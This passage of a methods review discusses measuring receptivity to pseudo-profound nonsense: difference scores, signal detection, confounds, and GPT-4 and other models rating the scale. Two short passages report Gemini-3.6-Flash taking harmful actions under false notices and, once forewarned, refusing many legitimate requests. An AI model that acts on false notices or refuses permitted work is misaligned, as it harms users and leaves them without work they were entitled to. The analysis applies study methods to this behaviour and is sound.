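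The paper notes that ratings of the quotations correlated significantly with reasoning in Study 4 but not in Study 3. The correlations were almost the same, though, at −.12 in Study 3 and −.14 in Study 4, and the second is significant only because Study 4 had twice as many participants. The correlation between nonsense ratings and reasoning changed more, weakening from −.33 to −.21. The correlations between sensitivity and reasoning were .23 and .10, a difference that could easily arise in samples of this size if the true value were the same. Pooling them gives about .14. This relationship is probably real, but it is a good deal weaker than the one between reasoning and the BSR score itself, so part of the BSR correlation probably reflects how generously people rate.

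Other correlations in Study 4 weakened more. BSR scores correlated with belief in conspiracy theories at .17 and with belief in alternative medicine at .24, but sensitivity correlated with those beliefs at only −.03 and −.08. Participants rated all these beliefs on scales, and someone who favours the upper end would score high on every one. Only paranormal belief still correlated clearly with sensitivity, at −.21.

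Later studies have reused the full design. *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, for example, used ten statements of each type. However, Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the controls do not closely match the nonsense. The quotations lack the buzzwords that fill the BSR sentences, so a participant who merely dislikes New Age vocabulary would get a high sensitivity score. Better controls would be meaningful sentences that use the same vocabulary.

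### The reliability of a difference score

A correlation of .10 might also be low because the difference score is a noisy measure. Subtracting one score from another removes what they have in common but leaves the measurement errors of both. *The reliability paradox* explains that, in tests of individual differences, if people who score high on one measure also score high on the other, subtraction removes much of the genuine variation between people, so error makes up a larger share of what remains.

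For two scores with reliabilities α₁ and α₂, standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the difference is

α(diff) = (α₁*s*₁² + α₂*s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference score, and the numerator is the part of that variance that is not error. In Study 4, the nonsense ratings had an alpha of .89 and a standard deviation of .82, the quotations had .80 and .67, and the two correlated at .43. This gives

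α(diff) = (.598 + .359 − .472) / (.672 + .449 − .472) ≈ .75.

The difference score was therefore less reliable than either of its components, but reliable enough to use. Measurement error does not explain its weak correlation with the reasoning test. Correcting for error in both the score and the test, whose alpha was .67, raises the correlation only from .10 to about .14.

The reliability of the difference depends heavily on *r*. If the two sets of ratings in Study 4 had correlated at .80 instead of .43, with everything else the same, it would have been about .32. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* makes the same point about measurements before and after a programme, using a simpler version of the formula for scores with equal variances. Difference scores can be reliable, but they become unreliable when the correlation between the components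 approaches the components' own reliabilities.

A difference score, even a reliable one, depends on the scores used to calculate it. In Study 4, sensitivity correlated at −.66 with the BSR, because a low nonsense rating automatically raises the difference. A researcher who reports that something predicts both low receptivity and high sensitivity may therefore be reporting much the same result twice.

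### Nonsense physics and the habit of agreeing

Evans and colleagues applied the idea of control items to physics. In three preregistered studies, with 365, 543 and 1,040 participants, Americans rated twenty BSR sentences for profundity and a set of physics statements for truthfulness. One of the nonsense items is a real law with its central words replaced by random terms. It mentions the "total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon", where a textbook might have "magnetic flux through a closed surface". In a separate check, people rated such items 4.59 out of 5 for sounding scientific and BSR sentences 2.15.

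In the first two studies, participants also rated ten real laws, including a version of the second law of thermodynamics. The real laws averaged 3.01 for truthfulness and the nonsense 2.75. With about 900 participants, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The researchers acknowledge that the real laws may have been too hard for participants to judge, but note that the laws' average was close to that of motivational quotations in the earlier studies.

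Ratings of the scientific nonsense correlated about as strongly with ratings of the real laws (.62) as with ratings of the BSR sentences (.60). Much of what the scientific scale measures may therefore be a habit of giving high ratings, or trust in anything that sounds like physics, so the correlation with the BSR sentences may not reflect a general weakness for nonsense.

Generosity does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, people who liked the BSR sentences should have favoured real laws about as much as fake ones. In fact, BSR ratings correlated at .34 with ratings of the real laws and at .59 with ratings of the fake ones. A partial correlation shows how much of the relationship between the two kinds of nonsense remains after holding ratings of the real laws constant:

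(.59 − .34 × .62) / √((1 − .34²)(1 − .62²)) ≈ .51.

Most of the relationship remains after this control. The control is imperfect because ratings of ten difficult laws only roughly measure how generously a person rates, so the .51 will still partly reflect that generosity.

The two-factor result is further evidence against a single rating habit, because such a habit would make the ratings of all twenty nonsense items correlate about equally. It is not conclusive, because a person could be lenient when rating profundity and strict when rating truth.

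The results for belief in science show how a receptivity score can mislead. People who trusted science more rated the scientific nonsense slightly higher (*r* = .12), which makes them look a little more gullible. But they also rated the real laws higher (.15), and the difference between their ratings of real and fake laws was, if anything, slightly larger than other people's (.07). They rated scientific language higher in general but were no worse at judging it. In the third study, scores on a seven-question science quiz did not significantly predict ratings of the nonsense, although ratings of the two kinds of nonsense were somewhat less closely related among people who scored well.

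Evans and colleagues also measured acquiescence directly. In the second study, 543 people completed a ten-item personality questionnaire with two opposing items for each trait, such as one describing the respondent as reserved and another as outgoing. Researchers normally reverse the score for one item in each pair before adding up the scores. Evans and colleagues reversed none, so a high total meant that someone had agreed with contradictory descriptions of themselves.

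Acquiescence correlated at .18 with receptivity to the BSR sentences and at .16 with receptivity to scientific nonsense. To control for it, the researchers used regression to remove the part of each receptivity score predicted by acquiescence, then correlated the remainder with their other measures. Faith in intuition's correlation with BSR ratings fell from .39 to .35, and its correlation with scientific nonsense ratings fell from .25 to .21. The correlations with social conservatism also fell slightly. These reductions were statistically significant but did not change the overall pattern. By the partial correlation formula, controlling for acquiescence would also lower the correlation between ratings of the two kinds of nonsense only from .60 to about .59.

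This rules out a simple habit of agreeing as the main explanation, but not a habit of giving high ratings for profundity or truth. A person might answer a personality questionnaire consistently and still rate every motivational quotation as profound. Acquiescence in the questionnaire shared only about 3 per cent of its variation with BSR scores, while ratings of motivational quotations in Pennycook's Study 4 shared about 18 per cent. Control items of the same type as the nonsense therefore detect more of this rating bias than a separate questionnaire can.

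### Measuring sensitivity and bias separately

Signal detection theory, which began in research on the senses, provides separate numbers for a respondent's ability to discriminate and their willingness to say yes. It starts from yes-or-no judgments. If the question is whether a statement is profound, a "yes" to a genuine saying is a hit and a "yes" to nonsense is a false alarm. Let *H* be the proportion of genuine sayings that get a yes and *F* the proportion of nonsense sentences that do. Then

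*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is 0 for someone who says yes equally often to both kinds of statement, and it rises as the two rates separate. The criterion, *c*, measures response bias. It is negative for a respondent who says yes readily and positive for one who is strict. Linguists can use the same measures for judgments about whether sentences are acceptable. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* explains that someone who is reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable has a "yes" bias.

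In an invented example, Rater A calls 90 per cent of genuine sayings and 70 per cent of nonsense sayings profound. Rater B calls 50 per cent of the genuine sayings and 20 per cent of the nonsense profound.

| | Genuine sayings called profound | Nonsense called profound | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Rater B | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

A and B have nearly equal values of *d′* and differ almost entirely in their criterion, although A would seem far more gullible than B if we looked only at the nonsense. With only ten items of each kind, *d′* for either rater would have a standard error of roughly 0.6 or 0.7, so a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

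The same calculation can be applied to actions. The forewarning cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29 to 7 per cent and its completion of legitimate requests from 89 to 48 per cent. If we count completed legitimate requests as hits and harmful actions as false alarms, the warning raised *c* from −0.34 to +0.76, making the model much stricter. It also lowered *d′* from about 1.8 to 1.4, so on these figures the model became no better at telling false notices from legitimate ones.

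These formulas need an adjustment when a respondent says yes to every item of one kind or to none, because *z* is then infinite. Researchers commonly replace 0 with 1/(2*N*) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items of that kind, as Puebla and colleagues did. With ten items of each kind, the highest possible *d′* is therefore about 3.3. The measures also assume that the impressions produced by the two kinds of item are normally distributed with equal variance. Yes-or-no answers provide no way to check this.

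Ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and the area under the curve (AUC) uses that extra information. The tester first counts only 5s as a yes and works out the hit and false-alarm rates, then does the same counting 4s and 5s, then 3s and above, and so on down the scale. Each step gives a point on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. Joining the points produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. A respondent who cannot discriminate gets .5 and one who discriminates perfectly gets 1.

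A simpler calculation gives the same number. If *G* is the rating of a randomly chosen genuine saying and *N* the rating of a randomly chosen nonsense sentence, then

AUC = P(*G* > *N*) + ½ P(*G* = *N*).

Suppose someone gives four genuine sayings ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four nonsense sentences ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 3. There are sixteen ways to pair a saying with a nonsense sentence. The saying has the higher rating in eleven pairs, the same rating in four, and the lower rating in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (11 + 2) / 16, or about .81.

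Researchers have used *d′* and *c* to test which of the two mechanisms links BSR scores with belief in false news. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* predicted that people with high BSR scores would have a lower threshold for accepting headlines. Its two studies, with 274 and 222 participants, found instead that higher BSR scores were correlated with lower sensitivity (−.25 for political headlines and −.22 for statements about COVID-19 vaccines). The correlation with *c* was −.14 in the first study and a non-significant −.07 in the second. This is fairly good evidence that the BSR measures more than leniency, since leniency alone would have affected *c* rather than *d′*.

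Puebla and colleagues' results are less clear. In their Chilean sample, receptivity correlated at −.21 with *d′* and −.19 with *c*, so high scorers tended to be both worse at telling true headlines from false ones and readier to call headlines true. Their measure of *c* was also less reliable. Scores on odd and even items correlated at only .21 for *c*, compared with .40 for *d′*, so measurement error has probably weakened receptivity's correlation with *c* more than its correlation with *d′*.

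### When difference scores mislead

The difference between average ratings depends on how a person uses the scale as well as on their sensitivity. The respondent above, with an AUC of .81, gave the genuine sayings an average of 3 and the nonsense an average of 2, a difference of 1. Suppose another person puts the eight statements in the same order but gives a 4 where the first gave a 3 and a 5 where the first gave a 4. The difference is now 1.5, although the second person is no better at telling genuine sayings from nonsense. The AUC is still .81, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

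Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show how much the way people use a rating scale can change their difference scores. They compare this to marking essays, where Higham had to lower his marks when he moved from Canada, where the average was about 70 per cent, to Britain, where it is nearer 62, though he hadn't changed his mind about any essay. In their calculations, imaginary participants rate true and fake news on a seven-point scale, and the two kinds of news always differ by one standard deviation in how true they seem. The difference score is 0.997 for participants who spread their answers over the whole scale, 1.184 for those who demand more evidence for high ratings, and 2.180 for those who answer mostly with 1s and 7s. The AUC varies by only 0.019 across the three groups.

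This problem also affected a study of Bad News, an online game that aims to protect players against fake news. The study had concluded that the game made people better at telling true posts from false ones. Average ratings had fallen for both kinds of post, but further for the false ones. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data from more than 1,200 players, they found that players had become more sceptical of true and false posts alike, with no significant change in AUC (.82 before the game and .83 after).

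A difference score is therefore most reliable when the people or conditions being compared use the scale in similar ways. It is least reliable when the thing under study, such as a warning or an instruction, changes how they use it. Averages near the end of a scale also call for caution, because a strict rater who already gives nonsense a 1 cannot rate it lower.

Another option is to use the two sets of ratings as separate predictors instead of subtracting one from the other. If both predict an outcome in the same direction, the outcome is related to finding things meaningful in general, and if they predict it in opposite directions, it is related to telling sense from nonsense. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) took this approach with 1,015 Swedish adults, who rated how meaningful they found seven nonsense sentences and seven genuine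 sayings on a scale from 1 to 6. In the regressions, people who rated the genuine sayings higher were more likely to have given to charity in the past year and to agree to answer extra questions to earn a small donation for a charity, while people who rated the nonsense higher were less likely to do either.

The separate ratings also help to explain why sensitivity correlated with cognitive reflection at .42 in this sample but with reasoning at only .10 in Pennycook's Study 4. In Sweden, more reflective people rated the nonsense lower (−.35) and the genuine sayings higher (.16), and both tendencies widened the gap between the two ratings. In Study 4, better reasoners rated both kinds of statement lower, so subtracting one rating from the other cancelled part of the effect. The Swedish participants judged meaningfulness rather than profundity, and a reader can easily find a proverb meaningful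 without finding it deep. Attention may also have contributed, since sensitivity correlated at .40 with the time people spent on the survey.

Neither *d′* nor AUC can replace the nonsense ratings. A reader who finds motivational quotations trite and rates every statement 1 has a *d′* of 0 and an AUC of .5, the same as someone who rates every statement 5. Only their average ratings show that the second person accepted the nonsense and the first did not.

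## Ruling out reflectiveness, ideology and familiarity as explanations

Control items can show that a high score reflects more than a tendency to rate everything highly, but not why some people find nonsense more profound than others do. People with high BSR scores tend to do worse on reasoning tests and, in some samples, to hold more conservative views, so the scale might just be measuring reasoning ability or ideology. Knowing where a sentence came from might also change how someone rates it.

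An influence on a test score is a confound if it changes the score without being part of the trait. Small print would be a confound, for example, because participants who misread the sentences would get misleading scores, so a tester would want to correct for eyesight. A mechanism is part of how the trait works, so correcting for it would remove some of what the test is meant to measure.

### Reflectiveness and ability

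Pennycook and colleagues treat reflectiveness, the disposition to stop and check a first answer, as a mechanism. On their account, reflective readers go beyond their first impression that a sentence is deep and ask what its words mean together. If they find no meaning, they consider that the fault may be in the sentence rather than in themselves.

This account is hard to test with correlations because reflection tests also measure ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses mathematical problems, so a person can fail one by not stopping to check or by being bad at mathematics. In Study 1, scores on the test correlated at .38 with the three-item numeracy test, or about .64 after correction for unreliability. In Study 2, the heuristics and biases problems correlated at .46 with a longer numeracy test and at .45 with fluid intelligence.

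A questionnaire about how much people enjoy effortful thinking should come closer to measuring willingness alone. Its correlation with BSR scores was weak in Study 2, and Evans and colleagues found a correlation of only −.04 among 543 people. These results count against the idea that willingness to think is what protects people, unless people report their own thinking inaccurately.

A rough calculation from the published correlations in Study 2 suggests that holding vocabulary, numeracy and fluid intelligence constant weakens the correlation between BSR scores and the heuristics and biases problems from −.34 to about −.18. Reflectiveness could account for what remains. But the three ability tests had alphas between .63 and .69, so they only partly control for ability, and better tests might weaken the correlation further. *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as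 less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of −.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people, using new AI-generated sentences.

Reflectiveness also leaves part of receptivity unexplained. In *Finding meaning in the clouds* (2019), Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested whether people who see patterns in noise also see meaning in nonsense. In the first experiment, 201 people rated how predetermined random sequences of coin flips seemed. Those who rated the sequences as more predetermined also gave the BSR sentences higher ratings (*r* = .35), and controlling for the Cognitive Reflection Test lowered the correlation only to .30. In the third experiment, participants read tables of patients who had or had not eaten a food additive and judged whether the additive affected a disease. People who made more errors on the tables with no real association tended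 to have higher BSR scores (*r* = .42, or .36 with the same control).

The control was a four-item test with an alpha of .59 in the third experiment, so it would have missed some differences in reflectiveness. A general readiness to see patterns does not explain the result. Participants in the third experiment also looked at grainy pictures, half of which contained a hidden object. Seeing objects that were not there correlated with BSR scores at .26, while finding the real ones correlated at only .02.

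### Asking people to explain their ratings

An experiment can separate reflection from ability, because a few minutes of thinking about a sentence does not change a person's intelligence. If prompting people to reflect lowers their ratings of nonsense, reflection is at least part of the mechanism.

Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang ran such experiments, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*. In the first, 136 people from the United States and Canada rated five nonsense sentences and five motivational quotations for profundity. They then explained in writing, in as much detail as they could, what each statement meant and why they had given it that rating, before rating the statements again. Four more experiments, each with 112 to 143 people, used a seven-point scale and covered more kinds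 of material, including scientific nonsense and false headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes.

Giving an explanation lowered people's ratings of the pseudo-profound nonsense but had no effect on their ratings of the scientific nonsense or the false headlines. Littrell proposes that reflection helps only when people already know enough to notice a problem. Someone who thinks hard about "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" can discover that they cannot say what it means, but when they think about a stiff photon, they may not know whether photons can be stiff and may reasonably blame their confusion on not knowing enough physics.

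A request to justify a rating might also hint that the rating was wrong. That hint alone is unlikely to explain the results, because it should have lowered ratings of the scientific nonsense and the false headlines too. Writing an explanation may also have made people stricter about profundity in general. Ruling this out would require ratings of the pseudo-profound nonsense to fall further than ratings of the quotations.

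The experiments support Pennycook's account for the kind of nonsense he studied. Reflectiveness is therefore not merely a confound in the BSR, and a researcher who removes it statistically and calls the remainder "gullibility" has removed part of the trait. The control does make sense for a different purpose, which is to find out whether the BSR predicts anything that a reasoning test would not. The results also limit how far anyone can generalise from the BSR, since a habit of reflection that protects a person from mystical language may do little against technical language. (Whether a reasoning mode protects a language model is a separate matter.)

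### Political ideology

Pennycook and colleagues asked the participants in Study 2 about their politics but did not analyse the answers. Sterling, Jost and Pennycook (2016) analysed them in *Are neoliberals more susceptible to bullshit?*, using the 163 participants who had completed the political questions. They expected supporters of free markets to be more receptive, because earlier research had linked conservatism with intuitive thinking. They acknowledged that the opposite was plausible, since liberals might be more open to New Age ideas.

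Belief in free markets correlated with BSR scores at .16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .01 to .31, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The observed correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for cognitive style (*p* = .53) or cognitive ability (*p* = .40). Those *p*-values imply remaining correlations of about .05 and .07. How liberal or conservative people called themselves did not significantly predict their scores.

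Sterling and colleagues also found that people with moderate views on free markets rated the nonsense highest, and those at either extreme rated it lower. This curved relationship, too, was no longer significant once they added either set of controls.

The way people use rating scales could produce the same curve. Someone who picks the middle option throughout would appear moderate about free markets and get a BSR score of 3, which is above the sample's average of about 2.6. Someone who agrees with everything would also appear moderate, because three of the five free-market items are worded against free markets. Study 2 had no control items, so we can't rule this out. Sterling and colleagues declined to draw strong conclusions from small online samples and a fairly new scale.

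In January 2016, Pfattheicher and Schindler asked 196 Americans to rate ten BSR sentences, a set of control items and six presidential candidates. People who called themselves conservative found the nonsense more profound, as did people who viewed the Republicans Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio and Donald Trump more favourably. Of the three candidates, the correlation was strongest for Cruz and weakest for Trump. Views of the three Democrats were not significantly related to how profound people found the nonsense.

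These results held when the researchers controlled for ratings of "mundane statements". But their example, "A wet person does not fear the rain", is one of Pennycook's motivational quotations. The control statements' average rating was 3.16, close to that of the quotations in Pennycook's studies and far above the 1.44 for his mundane statements. The control items therefore seem to have been motivational quotations, which makes the control more convincing because it means conservatives did not simply rate all inspiring language highly. The researchers did not, however, measure reflectiveness, education or religious belief, any of which might explain the correlation.

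*The complex relation between receptivity to pseudo-profound bullshit and political ideology* (Nilsson, Erlandsson and Västfjäll, 2019), a Swedish study of 985 adults, found that receptivity to pseudo-profound bullshit rose with social conservatism, resistance to change and, in particular, moral concern for loyalty, authority and purity. Most of these results remained after the researchers controlled for ratings of genuine aphorisms, cognitive reflection, numeracy, education, religiosity and spirituality, among other things. Reflectiveness therefore does not seem to explain the whole relationship between receptivity and social conservatism.

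On economic views, by contrast, receptivity was higher among people with middling views on equality and, after controlling for other aspects of ideology, among those who placed themselves on the economic left. Voters for socially liberal parties on the centre-right were the least receptive, and voters for the left-wing Greens were the most. Mother Jones (2019) reported the findings under the headline *Centrists Have Great Bullshit Radar (in Sweden, Anyway)*, which fits the centre-right social liberals but not the people with middling views on equality.

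### Whether the content of the items matters

Nilsson told PsyPost (2019) that different kinds of nonsense might attract people of different ideologies. The American data from Evans and colleagues support this to some extent. Social conservatism correlated more strongly with ratings of the BSR sentences (.29) than with ratings of scientific nonsense (.18), as did belief in free markets (.20 versus .04). Both differences were statistically significant.

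Attitudes to science may explain part of the gap. Social conservatives in these samples believed less in science (*r* = −.44), which could have made them warier of anything that sounded like physics. Yet they were also slightly worse at telling real laws from fake ones (*r* = −.13), so generous rating alone does not explain the correlation of .18.

If content matters, political nonsense should be the most revealing kind to test. In *Political Bullshit Receptivity and its Correlates*, Gligorić, Feddes and Doosje (2022) wrote three sets of it and gave them to 179 Americans, 185 Serbs and 170 people in the Netherlands. The first set had ten statements, such as "To politically lead the people means to always fight for them", which participants rated for persuasiveness. The second had five election slogans for an imaginary country called Gonfel, including "For better and stronger Gonfel!" The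 third had three longer political programmes for Gonfel, and participants rated how much they would support each one and how likely they would be to vote for the candidate. Participants also rated ten BSR sentences.

People who liked the political nonsense also tended to like the BSR sentences. Across the three countries, the correlations averaged .37 for statements, .28 for slogans and .31 for programmes. The table shows how each kind of nonsense correlated with a right-wing position on social issues.

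| Type of nonsense | United States | Serbia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR sentences | −.02 | .13 | .14 |
| Political statements | .07 | .14 | .24 |
| Slogans | .00 | .28 | .08 |
| Political programmes | .26 | .41 | .29 |

The earlier results for the BSR do not replicate in the American column, where social ideology had essentially no relation to ratings of the BSR sentences. Gligorić and colleagues also cite two studies by Hart and Graether, of which only the first found the correlation with conservatism. The .29 from Evans and colleagues deserves more weight because it comes from a sample about eleven times as large, but the correlation evidently varies from sample to sample.

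Only the political programmes correlated clearly with social ideology in all three countries. They are also the items most like an ordinary political choice, so a participant might support a vague programme because its tone suggested a party they liked. The researchers included three meaningful programmes but left them out of the analysis, so the correlations do not show whether right-wing participants were more receptive to empty programmes in particular or more willing to support programmes in general.

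The factual statements were not ideal controls either. One was that presidents and prime ministers have important political functions, which a person can know is true without finding it persuasive. The Americans rated the factual statements 1.83 on average for persuasiveness, compared with 3.14 for the political nonsense. As with the statements about babies needing attention, ratings this low make it hard to detect a generous rater.

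Belief in free markets was most consistently related to the political nonsense, with average correlations of .17, .18 and .20 for the three sets. Even this relationship varied by country. For example, the correlation for the programmes was .33 in the United States and .04 in Serbia.

Together, these studies suggest that social conservatism probably has a modest link to BSR scores, at least in the United States and Sweden. They do not support treating the BSR as a measure of ideology, because even a correlation of .29 leaves more than 90 per cent of the variation in scores unexplained. They also do not show that either political side is more gullible in general. Which group looks more gullible could depend on whether the scale uses only mystical sentences or only campaign slogans, so a tester who wants to compare political groups needs several kinds of nonsense, each with control items of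 the same kind.

### Familiar authors and impressive sources

Familiarity with Deepak Chopra might help someone recognise the style of a BSR sentence and dismiss it, or it might lead an admirer to rate the sentence higher. In Study 2 by Pennycook and colleagues, the 85 participants who knew who he was gave the BSR sentences an average rating of 2.3, compared with 2.6 among the others. They also gave lower ratings to his tweets, which were shown without his name. Studies 3 and 4 found no significant difference in BSR ratings between people who knew of him and people who did not.

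Familiarity seemed to matter more for sensitivity. In Study 4, sensitivity correlated significantly with reasoning only among people who did not know of Chopra. The correlation among those who did must have been around zero, but with 98 people in one group and 134 in the other, the gap could easily be due to chance. In Study 3, leaving out the people who knew of him also raised the correlation, from .23 to .31, so the effect may be real, but neither study is enough to establish it. Pennycook and colleagues are right to advise caution, and a tester can avoid the problem by generating new sentences from a vocabulary not associated with any famous author.

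There is clearer evidence that a named source changes ratings. Gligorić and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gligorić and Vilotijević in which people found pseudo-profound nonsense more profound when it was attributed to a famous author such as Einstein. In Littrell's experiments, half of the participants saw anonymous statements, and the other half saw the same kinds of statements attributed to famous leaders, famous scientists or mainstream news outlets. Littrell told Kara-Yakoubian that nonsense was generally more persuasive when it appeared to come from an expert. In some cases, scientific nonsense and fake news attributed to such sources were nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source, even after participants had written their explanations.

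Higher ratings for a famous source don't always indicate gullibility. Einstein was more likely than a random website to have meant something, so a reader who can't make sense of a sentence attributed to him has some reason to assume it has a meaning. The mistake is to treat his name as a substitute for finding that meaning.

Nonsense can also change how people judge the thing it accompanies. Evans and colleagues cite the finding by Turpin's group that people thought paintings were of higher quality when they had pseudo-profound titles than when they had mundane ones. Participants were judging the painting rather than the title, so someone who would give the title a low rating on the BSR might still be impressed by the painting. The BSR presents its sentences alone and attributes them only to "relevant websites", so researchers should not compare its scores with scores from a version that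 names a source.

### Whether the sentences mean something after all

Each explanation so far assumes that a high rating is a mistake. Dalton challenged that assumption in his 2016 commentary. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade, and she found it interesting even after he told her that a computer had written it. He explains that in Buddhism, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He compares the sentence to a Zen koan, a paradox that a student may contemplate for months. He thinks people need more than a few seconds to judge such a sentence, and that those who found the items profound may have had a more Eastern way of thinking.

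Dalton did not defend every item. He could not give a literal reading of "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", and he got nothing from a sentence about access to "the quantum soup itself".

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit* that the sentences are bullshit by Frankfurt's definition because they were randomly generated. That justifies the label, but a reader who finds a sound idea in such a sentence has not been fooled, any more than someone who recognises a true equation typed by a monkey has.

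Their empirical argument is stronger. If high ratings came from insight, people who reason well should give them more often, especially to the sentences that are easiest to find meaning in. The researchers went back to Study 2 and compared the five nonsense sentences rated highest on average with the five rated lowest. Better reasoners tended to rate both sets lower, and this relationship was significantly stronger for the highest-rated set, where ratings correlated at −.36 with performance on the heuristics and biases problems, against −.23 for the lowest-rated set. The highest-rated set was slightly more reliable (an alpha of .81, against .75), but a gap remains after correcting for this, with correlations of about −.46 and −.31.

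Two other findings count against Dalton's view. When Littrell's participants stopped to write out what the sentences meant, their ratings fell, although writing an explanation is not the same as meditating. Americans and Japanese were similarly receptive, which gives no support to the idea that an Eastern outlook raises the scores.

These findings are all averages, so individual readers like Dalton's friend may differ. On his Buddhist reading, "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena" contradicts "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and is less plausible, so the original sentence arguably passes Cohen's test for a reader who knows that tradition. Whether an item is meaningless can therefore depend on the reader's background. A tester can check by asking several people, including some who know the relevant tradition, to write down independently what each sentence means. If their paraphrases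 are similar, the sentence has a meaning and the tester should remove it from the scale. If their paraphrases all differ, the readers are probably supplying the meaning themselves.

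## Giving the rating scale to a language model

A language model can take the BSR almost exactly as a person does. The tester puts the original instructions and a sentence into the prompt, and the model returns a number from 1 to 5. Lenient rating can raise that number, as it can for a person. Other problems have no close human counterpart. For example, a model may have read the whole test, including the scoring key, during training.

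### The 2023 experiment

Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested GPT-4 and five smaller models: Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B, and Llama-2 13B with and without RLHF. All six are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but nobody seems to have tested models on the BSR in as much detail since.

The models rated the thirty nonsense sentences from Pennycook's Study 2, ten motivational quotations, and ten mundane statements. They also rated sixty new nonsense sentences. Thirty of these, such as "Your body belongs to the progressive expansion of success", came from the same sources as the originals. A program made the other thirty by replacing some of the nouns in the original sentences with related words.

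GPT-4 gave the original nonsense an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people. Herrera-Berg and colleagues conclude that people, unlike GPT-4, judged the sentences not to be profound, because the human average was below the scale's midpoint of 3. But only a 1 on this scale means "not at all profound", so people on average also rated the nonsense as profound to some degree.

### Leniency or credulity

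GPT-4 put the three types of statement in the same order as people did, with mundane statements lowest and quotations highest, but rated all three higher. The researchers used analysis of variance to test whether each model differed from people on average, and whether the difference depended on the type of statement (an interaction). Larger values of the statistic *F* are stronger evidence of an effect. Here an average difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if *F* is above about 4.0, and an interaction if it is above about 3.2.

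| Model | Average difference from people (*F*) | Interaction with statement type (*F*) | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 185.28 | 0.96 | Rated all types higher |
| Llama-2 with RLHF | 497.51 | 5.76 | Rated all types higher, especially nonsense |
| Llama-2 without RLHF | 302.01 | 10.42 | Rated all types higher, especially nonsense |
| Vicuna | 35.91 | 9.26 | Overrated only nonsense |
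| Flan-T5 XL | 0.42 | 10.18 | Overrated only nonsense |
| Tk-Instruct | 13.63 | 10.52 | Rated statements lower, including quotations |

GPT-4's interaction was far from significant, so the test gave no sign that it overrated nonsense more than other statements. If it added the same 1.14 points to everything, its averages would be about 4.2 for the quotations and 2.6 for the mundane statements. A habit of giving high ratings would explain a 2.6 for remarks like "Newborn babies require constant attention", whereas a tendency to overrate mystical language would not. With only ten quotations and ten mundane statements, the test could have missed a moderate extra tendency to overrate nonsense, but the result still fits lenient rating better than gullibility.

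The evidence of gullibility is stronger for Flan-T5 and Vicuna. Flan-T5 overrated the nonsense even though its ratings overall were no higher than people's. Tk-Instruct would seem the most sceptical model judging by its nonsense ratings alone, but it also underrated the motivational quotations. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on more than 1,600 tasks may have made Tk-Instruct overly cautious.

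### Two groups of people

The human ratings came from more than one group. Herrera-Berg and colleagues say the original study had 198 participants, the number Pennycook and colleagues recruited for Study 2. Those participants rated only nonsense items, and their average ratings for the generated sentences and the tweets combine to give the 2.56.

The human ratings of mundane statements must come from Study 3, the only study by Pennycook's group that included them. Nonsense averaged 2.72 in that study. If Study 3 were used throughout, GPT-4's average rating of nonsense would be about 0.98 above the human average instead of 1.14, which is still a large difference. People's average rating of quotations would be 0.33 above their average for nonsense, instead of 0.49. People would then seem slightly worse at telling the two apart, which would make it even harder to argue that GPT-4 was unusually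 bad at it.

### What the prompts changed

Besides the human instructions, Herrera-Berg and colleagues tried two few-shot prompts and seven chain-of-thought prompts. Both few-shot prompts lowered GPT-4's ratings of nonsense to about the human level without significantly changing its ratings of the quotations and mundane statements.

The few-shot prompts included one or three nonsense sentences, labelled "pseudo-profound bullshit", with an explanation that the combination of words had no meaning. Pennycook's participants received no such warning, and they would probably have given lower ratings if they had. The few-shot results therefore compare a model that was warned with people who were not, so they do not show that GPT-4 had reached the human level.

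After seeing these examples, GPT-4 became stricter only with the nonsense, which shows that it could distinguish the nonsense from the quotations. The forewarning about false notices, by contrast, made Gemini stricter with legitimate requests as well. But GPT-4 may only have recognised the New Age vocabulary of the examples, which the quotations lack.

The chain-of-thought prompts had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. Only one of the seven prompts instructed the model to think step by step, and because the rating was a single token, the model had to answer before it could write any steps. The other six instructed it to compare each statement with one or more mundane or motivational sentences.

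Two of these comparison prompts gave "The creative adult is the child who survived" as an example of a sentence that deserves a high rating. This sentence is one of the ten motivational quotations on the test, according to the list of items published by Turpin and colleagues. One of the prompts also mistakenly called it "this mundane sentence" while asking for a high rating.

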